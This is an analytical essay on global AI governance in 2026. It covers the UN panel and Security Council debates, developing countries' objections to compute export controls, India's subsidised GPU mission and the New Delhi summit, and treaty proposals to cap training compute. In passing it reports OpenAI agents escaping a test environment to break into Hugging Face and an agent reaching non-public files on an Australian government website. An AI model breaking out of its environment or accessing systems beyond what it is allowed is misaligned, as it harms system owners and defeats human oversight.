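The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The panel's findings inform governments but do not bind them.

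When Bengio briefed the Security Council in September, he named three threats that countries must face together: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Developing countries have long complained about concentration, and Bengio, who is best known for warning of the other two threats, gave it equal standing. But they may not mean the same thing by it. People who study extreme risks often mean that a government or company could use powerful AI to escape all checks, while a Belizean or Congolese minister is more likely to mean that a few foreign firms already own the machines. Widening access to modest amounts of compute would help with the minister's problem but do little to prevent a government or company from escaping checks.

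### China's new cooperation organisation

China offered an alternative the same month, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia besides China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

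Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian members, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. If so, the organisation has no members from the European Union, none from North America except Cuba, only three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and fewer than a fifth of Africa's countries. The group is sizeable but falls well short of representing the developing world.

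Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. His concrete offer was small. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or seven or eight a year for each member of the Group of 77. Neither the reported aims of the agreement nor Xi's pledge includes compute. American controls leave China short of chips, which gives it reason to be careful with them, and its companies can more easily share open-weight models. Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between these models and closed American systems.

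WAICO is outside the UN, though its members pledged to uphold the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. Four months later, the United States introduced licences for chip imports by five countries, including two of WAICO's founders, Indonesia and Brazil. The published accounts do not link the two events.

### The Security Council in September 2026

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting devoted to the subject. The speakers included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

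Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the meeting that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards that they had little part in shaping (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)). Her country has stronger grounds than almost any other to complain of technology denial, because it is on the American embargo list, but her reported remarks did not mention chips. She may have thought the Council was the wrong place to raise them, or her government may care less about chips than about having a say in the rules.

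The United States rejected the idea of a global say over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that bodies like it should share good practice and not set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Fu Cong, speaking for China, asked the Council to weigh development and security equally. The two countries with the most chips thus took rival positions, and neither position would give anyone else control of the chips.

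### Four objections

Speakers at these meetings often raise more than one grievance in the same sentence. It helps to ask whether ending compute restrictions would settle each one.

| Objection | What would meet it | Would ending compute restrictions be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers refuse to sell us chips | Freer exports | Yes, for buyers with money |
| Other countries write the rules | A vote where the decisions happen | No |
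| We depend on foreign clouds | Our own machines, or models we can run ourselves | Rarely |
| Extreme risks take attention from our needs | Money and staff for skills, power and connectivity | No |

Being refused chips is the complaint closest to the nuclear one, and the only one that export controls cause directly. It affects fewer countries than the rhetoric suggests, since most of Africa and Latin America now needs no licence for ordinary purchases. The countries that do face refusal, such as Haiti and South Sudan, have very little money to spend on chips. In its August 2026 report on AI and development, the World Bank told poorer countries to act quickly on power, connectivity and skills. Price and electricity probably limit most of these countries more than export controls do.

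The complaint still matters in embargoed countries, where the restrictions apply equally to armies and medical schools. Exempting small purchases in every country would remove much of the grievance with little harm to security.

One objection is that many countries have no vote on AI rules. The advisory body counted seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belonged to none of them. The objection bears on compute restrictions because somebody has to choose a threshold, change it and decide on exceptions. It applies equally to rules that have nothing to do with compute, such as standards for labelling AI content. Altman conceded the principle when he told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He did not say that the government in Kinshasa should make them, and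 his phrase "governments accountable to the people they serve" could refer to the American government alone.

**Depending on foreign clouds.** John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned the General Assembly that poor governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". Most of that dependence comes from cost and would remain after any restriction ended. Export controls can make it worse when they favour American companies over local ones, as both the quota rule and the rule of November 2026 did. A training cap would not make it worse unless only a few firms received licences to exceed it and everyone else had to rent their models.

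Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses. Auditing costs less than the other two, so a country that cannot afford a frontier cluster might still afford the people and machines to test someone else's model.

**Paying too much attention to extreme risks.** Raman Jit Singh Chima raised a related worry in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), given for the Association for Progressive Communications. He said that AI was occupying institutions already under strain, and that governments were being pressed to leap ahead to AI while still working on digital governance. He was talking about AI as a whole, not extreme risks in particular, but his argument extends easily to them because 2.2 billion people are still offline and a small foreign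 ministry may have one person for all of this. Such a ministry would have little to do under a compute rule, but negotiating one might take up much of its staff time.

### The reply that unsafe AI harms everyone

Supporters of restrictions answer the first and last objections by arguing that dangerous AI does not stay in the country that built it. Bengio told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". An example came from Australia the same day, when its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached files that were not public. No Australian had trained the model or approved the test.

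Poorer countries would often be hit harder than Australia. Their hospitals and banks tend to have weaker defences against cyberattacks, and they would have fewer vaccines and hospital beds in a pandemic that began with an engineered pathogen. On this argument, a government such as Bangladesh's or Zambia's has its own reasons to want limits on the largest training runs, even if no company in the country will ever attempt one, and it would give up nothing it could use soon.

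The argument is good, but it proves less than some of its supporters would like. It justifies restraining whoever can build the dangerous models, for now a handful of companies in two countries. Refusing a few hundred chips to a Congolese university does not make Congolese people any safer. The argument also strengthens the demand for a vote, because people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in how much of it others may take. The UN's release for the Geneva meeting noted that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules.

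The reply is least persuasive on timing. A minister can accept that a frontier model might cause a catastrophe and still ask why her country should spend scarce diplomatic effort on it when the United States has told the Security Council that it will not accept global rules. The July break-in made the danger less speculative than when most of these positions took shape, but it did not give Belize any means of stopping another one.

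### Disagreements among developing countries

Pakistan has come closest to supporting restrictions. In September 2026 it backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix report. A year earlier its defence minister had said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" (Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*). Pakistan knows both sides of the argument, as a nuclear power that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was a target of supplier controls. It has also joined WAICO.

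Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that a few companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, and he called for regulation. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. These leaders may well accept strict rules for the largest developers if the UN writes them. Others care less about whether the UN is the forum. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI.

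Zambia concentrates on building AI capacity. Its ambassador, Chola Milambo, argued in May 2026 for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions. iAfrica's *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum* reports that he was speaking at an event Zambia organised with China. The two countries lead a group of UN members that promotes AI training. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chose to work with industry. In July he helped launch a UN commission on AI with more than 40 members, including executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. An open letter complained that none of the members came from civil society or universities. That same week, the Global South coalitions in Geneva were asking the UN to hold such corporations to account.

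A few governments do not want the UN to lead at all. When the General Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Countries outside an export-control regime usually call it denial, but some change their position once they are offered membership. India did more than any other country to popularise the phrase "technology denial", yet it has since joined three of the four main export-control groups and applied in 2016 to join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, which asks the UN for non-discriminatory access to AI, has blocked that application on the ground that India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

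## India's subsidised GPUs and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

Through the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government subsidises start-ups, researchers and public bodies that rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, from private companies. These suppliers had offered more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026. In February 2026 India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began with a British summit on AI safety, and used it to promote the sharing of AI resources. Ninety countries endorsed the summit's declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

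### How the mission buys computing time

The mission began in March 2024 with Rs 104 billion for five years, about $1.2 billion at Rs 87 to the dollar. According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), the largest share, Rs 46 billion, is for compute. Model development has Rs 20 billion, and the Safe & Trusted AI programme has Rs 205 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

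Data-centre companies own the chips. They bid to supply each type, and the lowest bid becomes the price for that type. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta. The first round brought in 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. The total had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), against an original target of 10,000.

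The pool also includes slower chips, so its 45,000 GPUs do not equal 45,000 H100s. Still, this one Indian programme gathered nearly as many chips as the 49,000 H100s that the abandoned US quota would have allowed the whole country.

The average lowest bid is about Rs 115 an hour. An H100 costs about Rs 140 ($1.61) an hour, less than a third of the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024. The government then pays up to 40 per cent of the price, which would bring an H100 down to Rs 84. Officials usually advertise a rate of Rs 65 an hour, which is too low for an H100 and is probably an average that includes cheaper chips.

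Users apply through a government portal, which checks their identity against official databases. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science describes the rules. An established researcher can automatically get up to 5,000 GPU-hours on up to 50 GPUs if chips are available, but without a subsidy. Students need someone at their institution to vouch for them, and small companies need clearance from government start-up centres. A committee reviews requests for more time or any subsidy, considering the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience.

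The committee could ask about dangerous models when it considers social benefit, but none of its criteria requires it to. The portal does give the government a record of who receives how much compute. SB 1047 would have made cloud companies collect similar information about their largest customers, whereas India collects it to distribute the chips.

### Who got the chips

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Government bodies had 78 of them, start-ups and small firms 76, and academics and students only 36. Mint's *After startups, Centre to subsidize AI chips for government bodies* reports that by the middle of the year 106 government bodies were using the GPUs, including several state police departments. The technology ministry had also asked every other ministry to estimate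 its needs.

The number of projects had risen to 237 by August, with 9.3 million GPU-hours approved, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages 39,000 hours per project, or between four and five chips running for a year. If every chip were an H100 running at 30 per cent of peak, the 237 projects together would perform about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU applies to a single model.

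A few model developers get far more. The government received over 500 proposals to build Indian foundation models (general models that others can adapt) and chose 12 developers in the first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Mint reports that the government has committed Rs 21.9 billion in GPU subsidies and cash to 12 start-ups, or about $21 million each.

The official figure of 9.3 million hours probably leaves out most of the developers' computing time. By November 2025 the government had committed Rs 4.4 billion in subsidies, enough for at least 29 million hours even if they covered the full price of the most expensive chips. The developers keep the rights to their models, but the state is set to acquire 1 to 2 per cent of the start-up Sarvam AI through financial instruments linked to its subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take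 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

### Idle chips

Much of the pool seems to be idle. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in October 2026 that customers were not using nearly 80 per cent of the GPUs, according to Financial Express. A year earlier, the Centre for Society and Policy had counted 22,754 GPUs as allocated to users, but a user can hold an allocation without running anything on it, and the pool has grown since. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

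Rhodium attributes this to how few Indian companies train models. Large IT firms prefer global clouds because these meet the rules of the many countries where the firms have customers. Most start-ups build applications on established cloud platforms, where deployment is easier and faster. Indian AI start-ups also raised only $1.3 billion in 2025, 0.6 per cent of the world total.

India's experience complicates the case for public compute in poorer countries. Cheap chips remove one obstacle for a start-up but are of little use without engineers, data, investors and customers.

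The government plans to let suppliers rent their chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, so that the suppliers stay profitable until Indian demand grows. Large rentals to companies from embargoed countries may need the US government's permission under the American rule of November 2026.

For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to applicants. This moves the risk of low demand from the suppliers to taxpayers. At the average price so far, running 10,000 chips around the clock for five years would cost about Rs 50 billion, more than the mission's entire compute budget. The state will therefore need lower bids, fewer hours or more money. In November the government relaxed the rules to let companies with fewer chips bid, the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reported.

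Mint puts the mission's spending at Rs 9.7 billion by mid-2026, only about 9 per cent of the total, more than two years into a five-year programme. The government also cut the budget for the financial year ending in March 2026 from Rs 20 billion to Rs 8 billion. Even so, India has spent over $100 million, while California has spent nothing on CalCompute.

### How large the models are

Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Late in 2026 the government presented three more models. EKA-1, from the start-up Soket AI, has 26 billion parameters. The other two, from ZenteiQ, have 2 billion and 5 billion. ZenteiQ trained its models on Google's own AI chips.

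Soket AI trained EKA-1 on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the formula used above for European models, that took at most 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold and a little over 1 per cent of the American one. Sarvam's largest model would have needed about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, even if every parameter had been used for every token. No 10^26 threshold now in force would affect any of these developers.

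The whole pool is large enough to cross that threshold. If all 45,000 chips were H100s in one place, a single user could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months. But the chips belong to more than a dozen companies, and no Indian developer has asked for nearly that many. The state has also ordered its own machine for a government data centre in Delhi, which would run at about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. That equals roughly 1,100 H100s if both speeds are measured in the same number format.

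### What the summit produced on compute

India presented the mission at the summit as a model for other countries. In one account of the event, the Press Information Bureau contrasted the mission with the situation in countries where advanced infrastructure is "concentrated in the hands of a few corporations". The summit itself achieved much less on sharing compute.

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not mention compute or chips. Its signatories "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as "a voluntary and non-binding framework" for access to basic AI resources. In diplomatic language, taking note of something is weaker than agreeing to it. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund all endorsed the declaration, which requires almost nothing of them.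 Only 12 African countries endorsed it.

Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official who chaired the summit's working group on AI resources with Kenya and Egypt, presented a more specific idea called MAITRI. It would be a platform through which countries share compute, data and models, and each country could adapt it. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Garg called the platform non-binding, voluntary and modular. The declaration does not mention it.

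At the same session, Kalpa Impact released a draft report on opening up computing resources and asked for comments. Like MAITRI, the draft does not require anyone to provide chips. The Rockefeller Foundation, which supported the work, said that philanthropy could reduce the risk for other investors.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies voluntarily promised to share findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. They can report their progress through an existing voluntary scheme, according to the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up. Neither promise concerns compute, and António Guterres only requested a $3 billion fund. The compute funding that backed the summit's message was therefore India's own, and it pays for Indian users.

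In the session where Garg spoke, Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan company Qhala, said that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. The 2.5 million hours are equivalent to only about 285 GPUs running all year. Her estimate probably reflects what today's teams could use, and it would grow if more people had access.

If Rhodium is right about the idle GPUs, India could supply those hours in about three days. At the H100 price of Rs 140 an hour, the hours would cost about $4 million, or a third of one per cent of the mission's budget. A MAITRI scheme that opened idle Indian chips to African researchers would be cheap, but the declaration does not offer one. Gitau said she was negotiating with the UN Development Programme and Italy for 1.5 million hours.

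Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance doubted that countries could share machines across long distances, because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between India and Indonesia and many governments want data to stay in their own countries. Data laws are the more serious obstacle, because the delay matters for services that must answer users immediately but hardly affects a training run that lasts weeks.

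Other speakers questioned the focus on hardware. Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest fund Current AI, warned against "white elephant" data centres that nobody uses and wanted more money for open-source software and safe ways to share data. Rhodium's estimate eight months later supports his warning.

### Safety at four summits

The summits have given less and less space to severe risks.

| Summit | What governments endorsed on safety | What companies promised |
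|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Government testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for severe risks | 16 companies would not develop or release models whose risks they could not keep within limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories listed safety among many aims; the US and UK refused to sign | No joint safety commitment |
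| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" | Findings on AI use and tests in more languages |

None of the four summits proposed a limit on compute, so supporters of compute caps had no existing agreement to lose. The Seoul promise came closest because it could have stopped a training run, but companies set their own limits. The New Delhi summit produced a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice, which might help a country with a small budget check a model before using it.

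Critics were already complaining before the New Delhi summit that safety was losing its place. After the Paris summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity and urged the next host not to repeat it. By his standard New Delhi did worse, because its declaration names no severe risks. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it did not address national security enough, yet it endorsed the weaker New Delhi one. The New Delhi declaration's vagueness helps explain why so many rivals could accept it.

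Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed coalitions of countries that need cloud and compute access, and suggested that these coalitions could also run pilot projects on AI safety. Summit participants kept weak versions of both ideas but did not connect them.

The South Centre welcomed the change of emphasis, arguing that earlier AI meetings contributed to a system that marginalised many developing countries' priorities and that the New Delhi summit showed how to put them first. *AI Governance from the South*, by the Indian advocacy group IT for Change, similarly argues that institutions in richer countries have narrowed AI governance to managing risks in use, leaving out labour, energy and water.

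But some critics of the big AI companies also disliked the New Delhi outcome. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* argues that the companies' commitments serve to spread their products with little regard for harm to people or the environment. On this view, emphasising access can benefit the companies that sell it.

### Restriction as such, or restriction by others

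India's official statements mostly object to dependence. Digital India, a government website, notes that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Jitin Prasada, a minister of state, told parliament in August 2026 that the government knew the risks of limited domestic capacity in chips, models and research. These statements resemble the older Indian complaint about technology denial, but they treat it as a reason to build capacity at home rather than to demand an end to all controls.

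India also takes part in controls and does not reject restriction on principle. It licenses exports of its own sensitive technology. During the New Delhi summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI and protect sensitive technology from rivals. It had earlier endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which warned of severe risks.

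At home, however, India has been reluctant to restrict AI developers. In March 2024 the technology ministry told platforms to get explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", advise against a separate AI law for now, and set no compute threshold.

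The government is much stricter about content. Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit, require platforms to label AI-generated material and to remove unlawful posts within three hours of an official order.

India accepts controls on exports and content when it helps to run them, but resents controls on supply that others impose. It also dislikes rules that might slow its own developers, whoever writes them. A cap on training runs at 10^26 FLOP would be different, because it would not affect any of the Indian models described above. Indian officials would probably care most about whether the threshold could later be lowered and whether India would have a vote on it.

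## Treaty proposals to cap training compute, and what they offer other countries

Researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements that would limit how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. No government has adopted one. The drafts set out what a worldwide cap would require of countries with no frontier developer and what those countries would get in return, which is often very little. Two of the drafts set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold and less than the Swiss team used to train Apertus 70B.

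### A cap with one exempt laboratory

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), written around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, drafts a treaty that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI start-up Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI. A later review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists Akash Wasil as co-author of the 2023 paper.

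The treaty would set two thresholds for training compute. States would forbid anyone, including their armed forces, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use an AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers and users of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as information security requirements and outside audits. States would also ban AI at or above human level, regardless of training compute.

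The ban on possession makes the cap much harsher than a limit on new training. Read literally, it outlaws the copies of Llama 3.1 405B that people have already downloaded. The lower threshold would affect universities, since a single H100 at 30 per cent of peak performs 10^21 operations in under six weeks. Miotti also counts only 32-bit operations, which is a drafting mistake or close to one. Developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that the cap covers hardly any modern training runs.

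States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over independent evaluators and an international agency to verify compliance. Until those talks succeeded, no outsider would have a right to check a country's report.

Miotti's proposal would keep research on algorithms legal. It defines "algorithmic improvement" but never uses the term in an obligation. To account for better algorithms, states would review the thresholds every year in Geneva. Miotti expects them to lower the thresholds, so the rules would apply to smaller and smaller machines over time.

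The treaty exempts nobody from the cap, but a companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposes an exemption for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Scientists from all the signatory countries would work there under tight security, and only they could train models above the cap. A separate proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would put the work in a single facility and outlaw all other advanced AI development.

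The treaty's one-sentence benefit clause would have each state "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but it does not commit any state to provide chips, models or money. In the companion paper, countries that join MAGIC get access to its technical expertise, while those that stay out face export controls on hardware and perhaps sanctions. Universities could continue their work below the lower threshold but would receive nothing else. Miotti sketched a timetable in which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the Bletchley summit, but none did.

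### A halt that also covers research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to the most advanced AI development that could last for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper is by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

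The proposed agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing one. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspection, use only training techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, before starting. Smaller runs would not need approval. An international technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the compute limits, unless the United States or China objected.

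The rules on hardware start at a much smaller scale. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, such as three ordinary eight-chip servers, would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. They chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even under favourable assumptions. Empire AI's first machine in Buffalo and the planned Czech AI factory in Ostrava are both well above the limit.

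The proposal would also restrict research, which it acknowledges is normally a bad idea. It uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and an undeclared cluster could train it in about a week. The agreement would therefore restrict work on better general training methods, training across scattered machines and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach anything the technical body put in its prohibited category. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

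To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and governments would track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of the people monitored would therefore be academics and students.

The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and they could admit other countries to it. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A member outside the council, such as Brazil, could object to particular inspectors but could not stop the inspection. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, and its technical body could change the thresholds unless a council member vetoed the change.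 A country like India would therefore have no vote on whether to lower the thresholds.

Other countries that joined would mainly gain permission to buy and make AI chips and to keep running existing models under supervision. Their chip purchases would carry a presumption of approval, while non-members could expect refusal. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive to join. The council members would pay the regular budget, so a poor country would not be billed for inspections, but no one would be obliged to provide it with compute.

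The penalties are much more detailed than the benefits. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come first. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

### Designs that begin with the exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal by a former OpenAI employee, would make access part of the agreement from the start. Its name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep dangerous systems and the chips to build them from non-members. Members would be entitled to the benefits because they accept the burden of regulation, and the controls on non-members would protect both the regulation and the benefits.

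Chips for Peace would regulate only frontier models with particular dangerous capabilities, which developers would test for before release. It would not cap compute, and O'Keefe gives no figure in FLOP. States would monitor the largest users of cloud compute to find out who might be building a model with those capabilities. An intergovernmental organisation would set standards, member states would write them into their own laws, and inspectors and fellow members would check the results.

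States that stand to gain most from AI would have to help provide the benefits. O'Keefe suggests cash, training, subsidised access to finished models, help in adapting them and dedicated capacity for running them. He wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when the members decide what to offer, since each country will need something different.

A more recent plan shares O'Keefe's premise but would set binding rules only for the most advanced systems. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, divides AI governance into three layers. The only binding layer would cover loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to systems trained with 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP or more that had also demonstrated capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. In the second layer, countries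 would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports. In the third, they would decide everything else themselves.

He models his proposal on banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure could bring down the whole system. Regulators identify those banks by size and other criteria, such as how hard they would be to replace, which is why he adds demonstrated capability to the compute threshold. He does not say what a developer above the threshold would have to do, so the binding layer could be a cap, a licence or a duty to run tests.

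| | Miotti's treaty | Scher and colleagues' agreement | O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Stauffacher's three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safety rules from 10^21 | Ban above 10^24 (10^23 for further training of older models), approval from 10^22 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 10^26 to 10^27 plus demonstrated capability |
| Smaller clusters | Few duties, but states report "large concentrations" | Declared and inspected above 16 H100-equivalents | Few constraints | National rules only |
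| Who verifies | States report on themselves, with an agency to follow | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence services | An intergovernmental organisation and fellow members | The UN's scientific panel reviews the threshold |
| Algorithm research | Legal | Restricted | Legal | Legal |
| What other states get | A promise to cooperate, and expertise from MAGIC | Supervised chips and continued use of existing models | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Help with open models, shared regional compute |
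| What universities get | Nothing specific | Exceptions for applied research | Nothing specific | Regional centres with guaranteed compute |

### What other countries have to sell

Sastry and colleagues mention two arguments that people make for benefit sharing. The first is that everyone in the world bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should share the gains. The second is that the benefits are part of an exchange. Their example of such an exchange is the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement that they say can be crudely described as payment for genetic resources.

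A country can claim a share because AI puts it at risk, but it can only bargain for one if it has something to offer. Zambia could promise not to train a model above 10^24 FLOP, but it would give up almost nothing by doing so, and the promise would be worth little to Washington or Beijing. Malaysia, India and the Gulf states have more to offer because they host large data centres, and companies that wanted to escape a cap might move there. A treaty that rewarded countries according to how much they could undermine the cap would therefore favour middle-income countries over poor ones. It might also encourage a government to build some capacity to be rewarded for limiting it. O'Keefe's scheme avoids these problems by directing benefits especially to members in the global South, whatever they would otherwise have built, so it rests partly on fairness.

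Most benefit-sharing plans do not require countries to accept limits on compute in return. Examples include several ideas from a September 2025 expert workshop, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published before the New Delhi summit. The experts proposed that India's PARAM supercomputers anchor a hub for partner countries, which would give out compute credits and host models in many languages. They also suggested pooling patents, as health organisations have done to spread medicines. Their other proposals were needs-based coalitions and a review, led by poorer countries, of AI's effects there after release.

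An earlier proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could do the sharing. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, acquire or build AI systems, and adapt them for people the market serves badly.

Stauffacher insists that risk obligations and access be negotiated together, and he wants this done in the UN's Global Dialogue. He thinks most countries will reject any binding regime if those who hold the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The Geneva meeting that month produced no pledges of chips or money, a poor sign for a bargain that depends on funding being, in his words, "real, funded, and early".

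### Whether anyone could enforce the benefits

If a country broke a compute cap, the others might detect the data centre and could stop selling it chips. A country that accepted the cap but then stopped receiving the promised money would have far fewer ways to respond.

Miotti's treaty sends disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, but there would be little to dispute because it doesn't specify how much any country owes another. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any member could complain, with deadlines in hours and days. But the council would rule by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could lose a case without its own consent. O'Keefe's main sanction is expulsion, which cuts a country off from frontier chips and software. That would deter a small recipient but not the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. He admits that funding has been a persistent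 problem in arms control and that he has no solution.

How much a recipient can rely on a benefit also depends on its form. A supplier can switch off access to a model at any time, and a legislature can cancel next year's payment. Chips are harder to take back once they have arrived, though they become outdated quickly. Nobody can take back published model weights. But suppliers worry most about the benefits that a recipient can keep. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", and he thinks the scheme may depend on preventing this.

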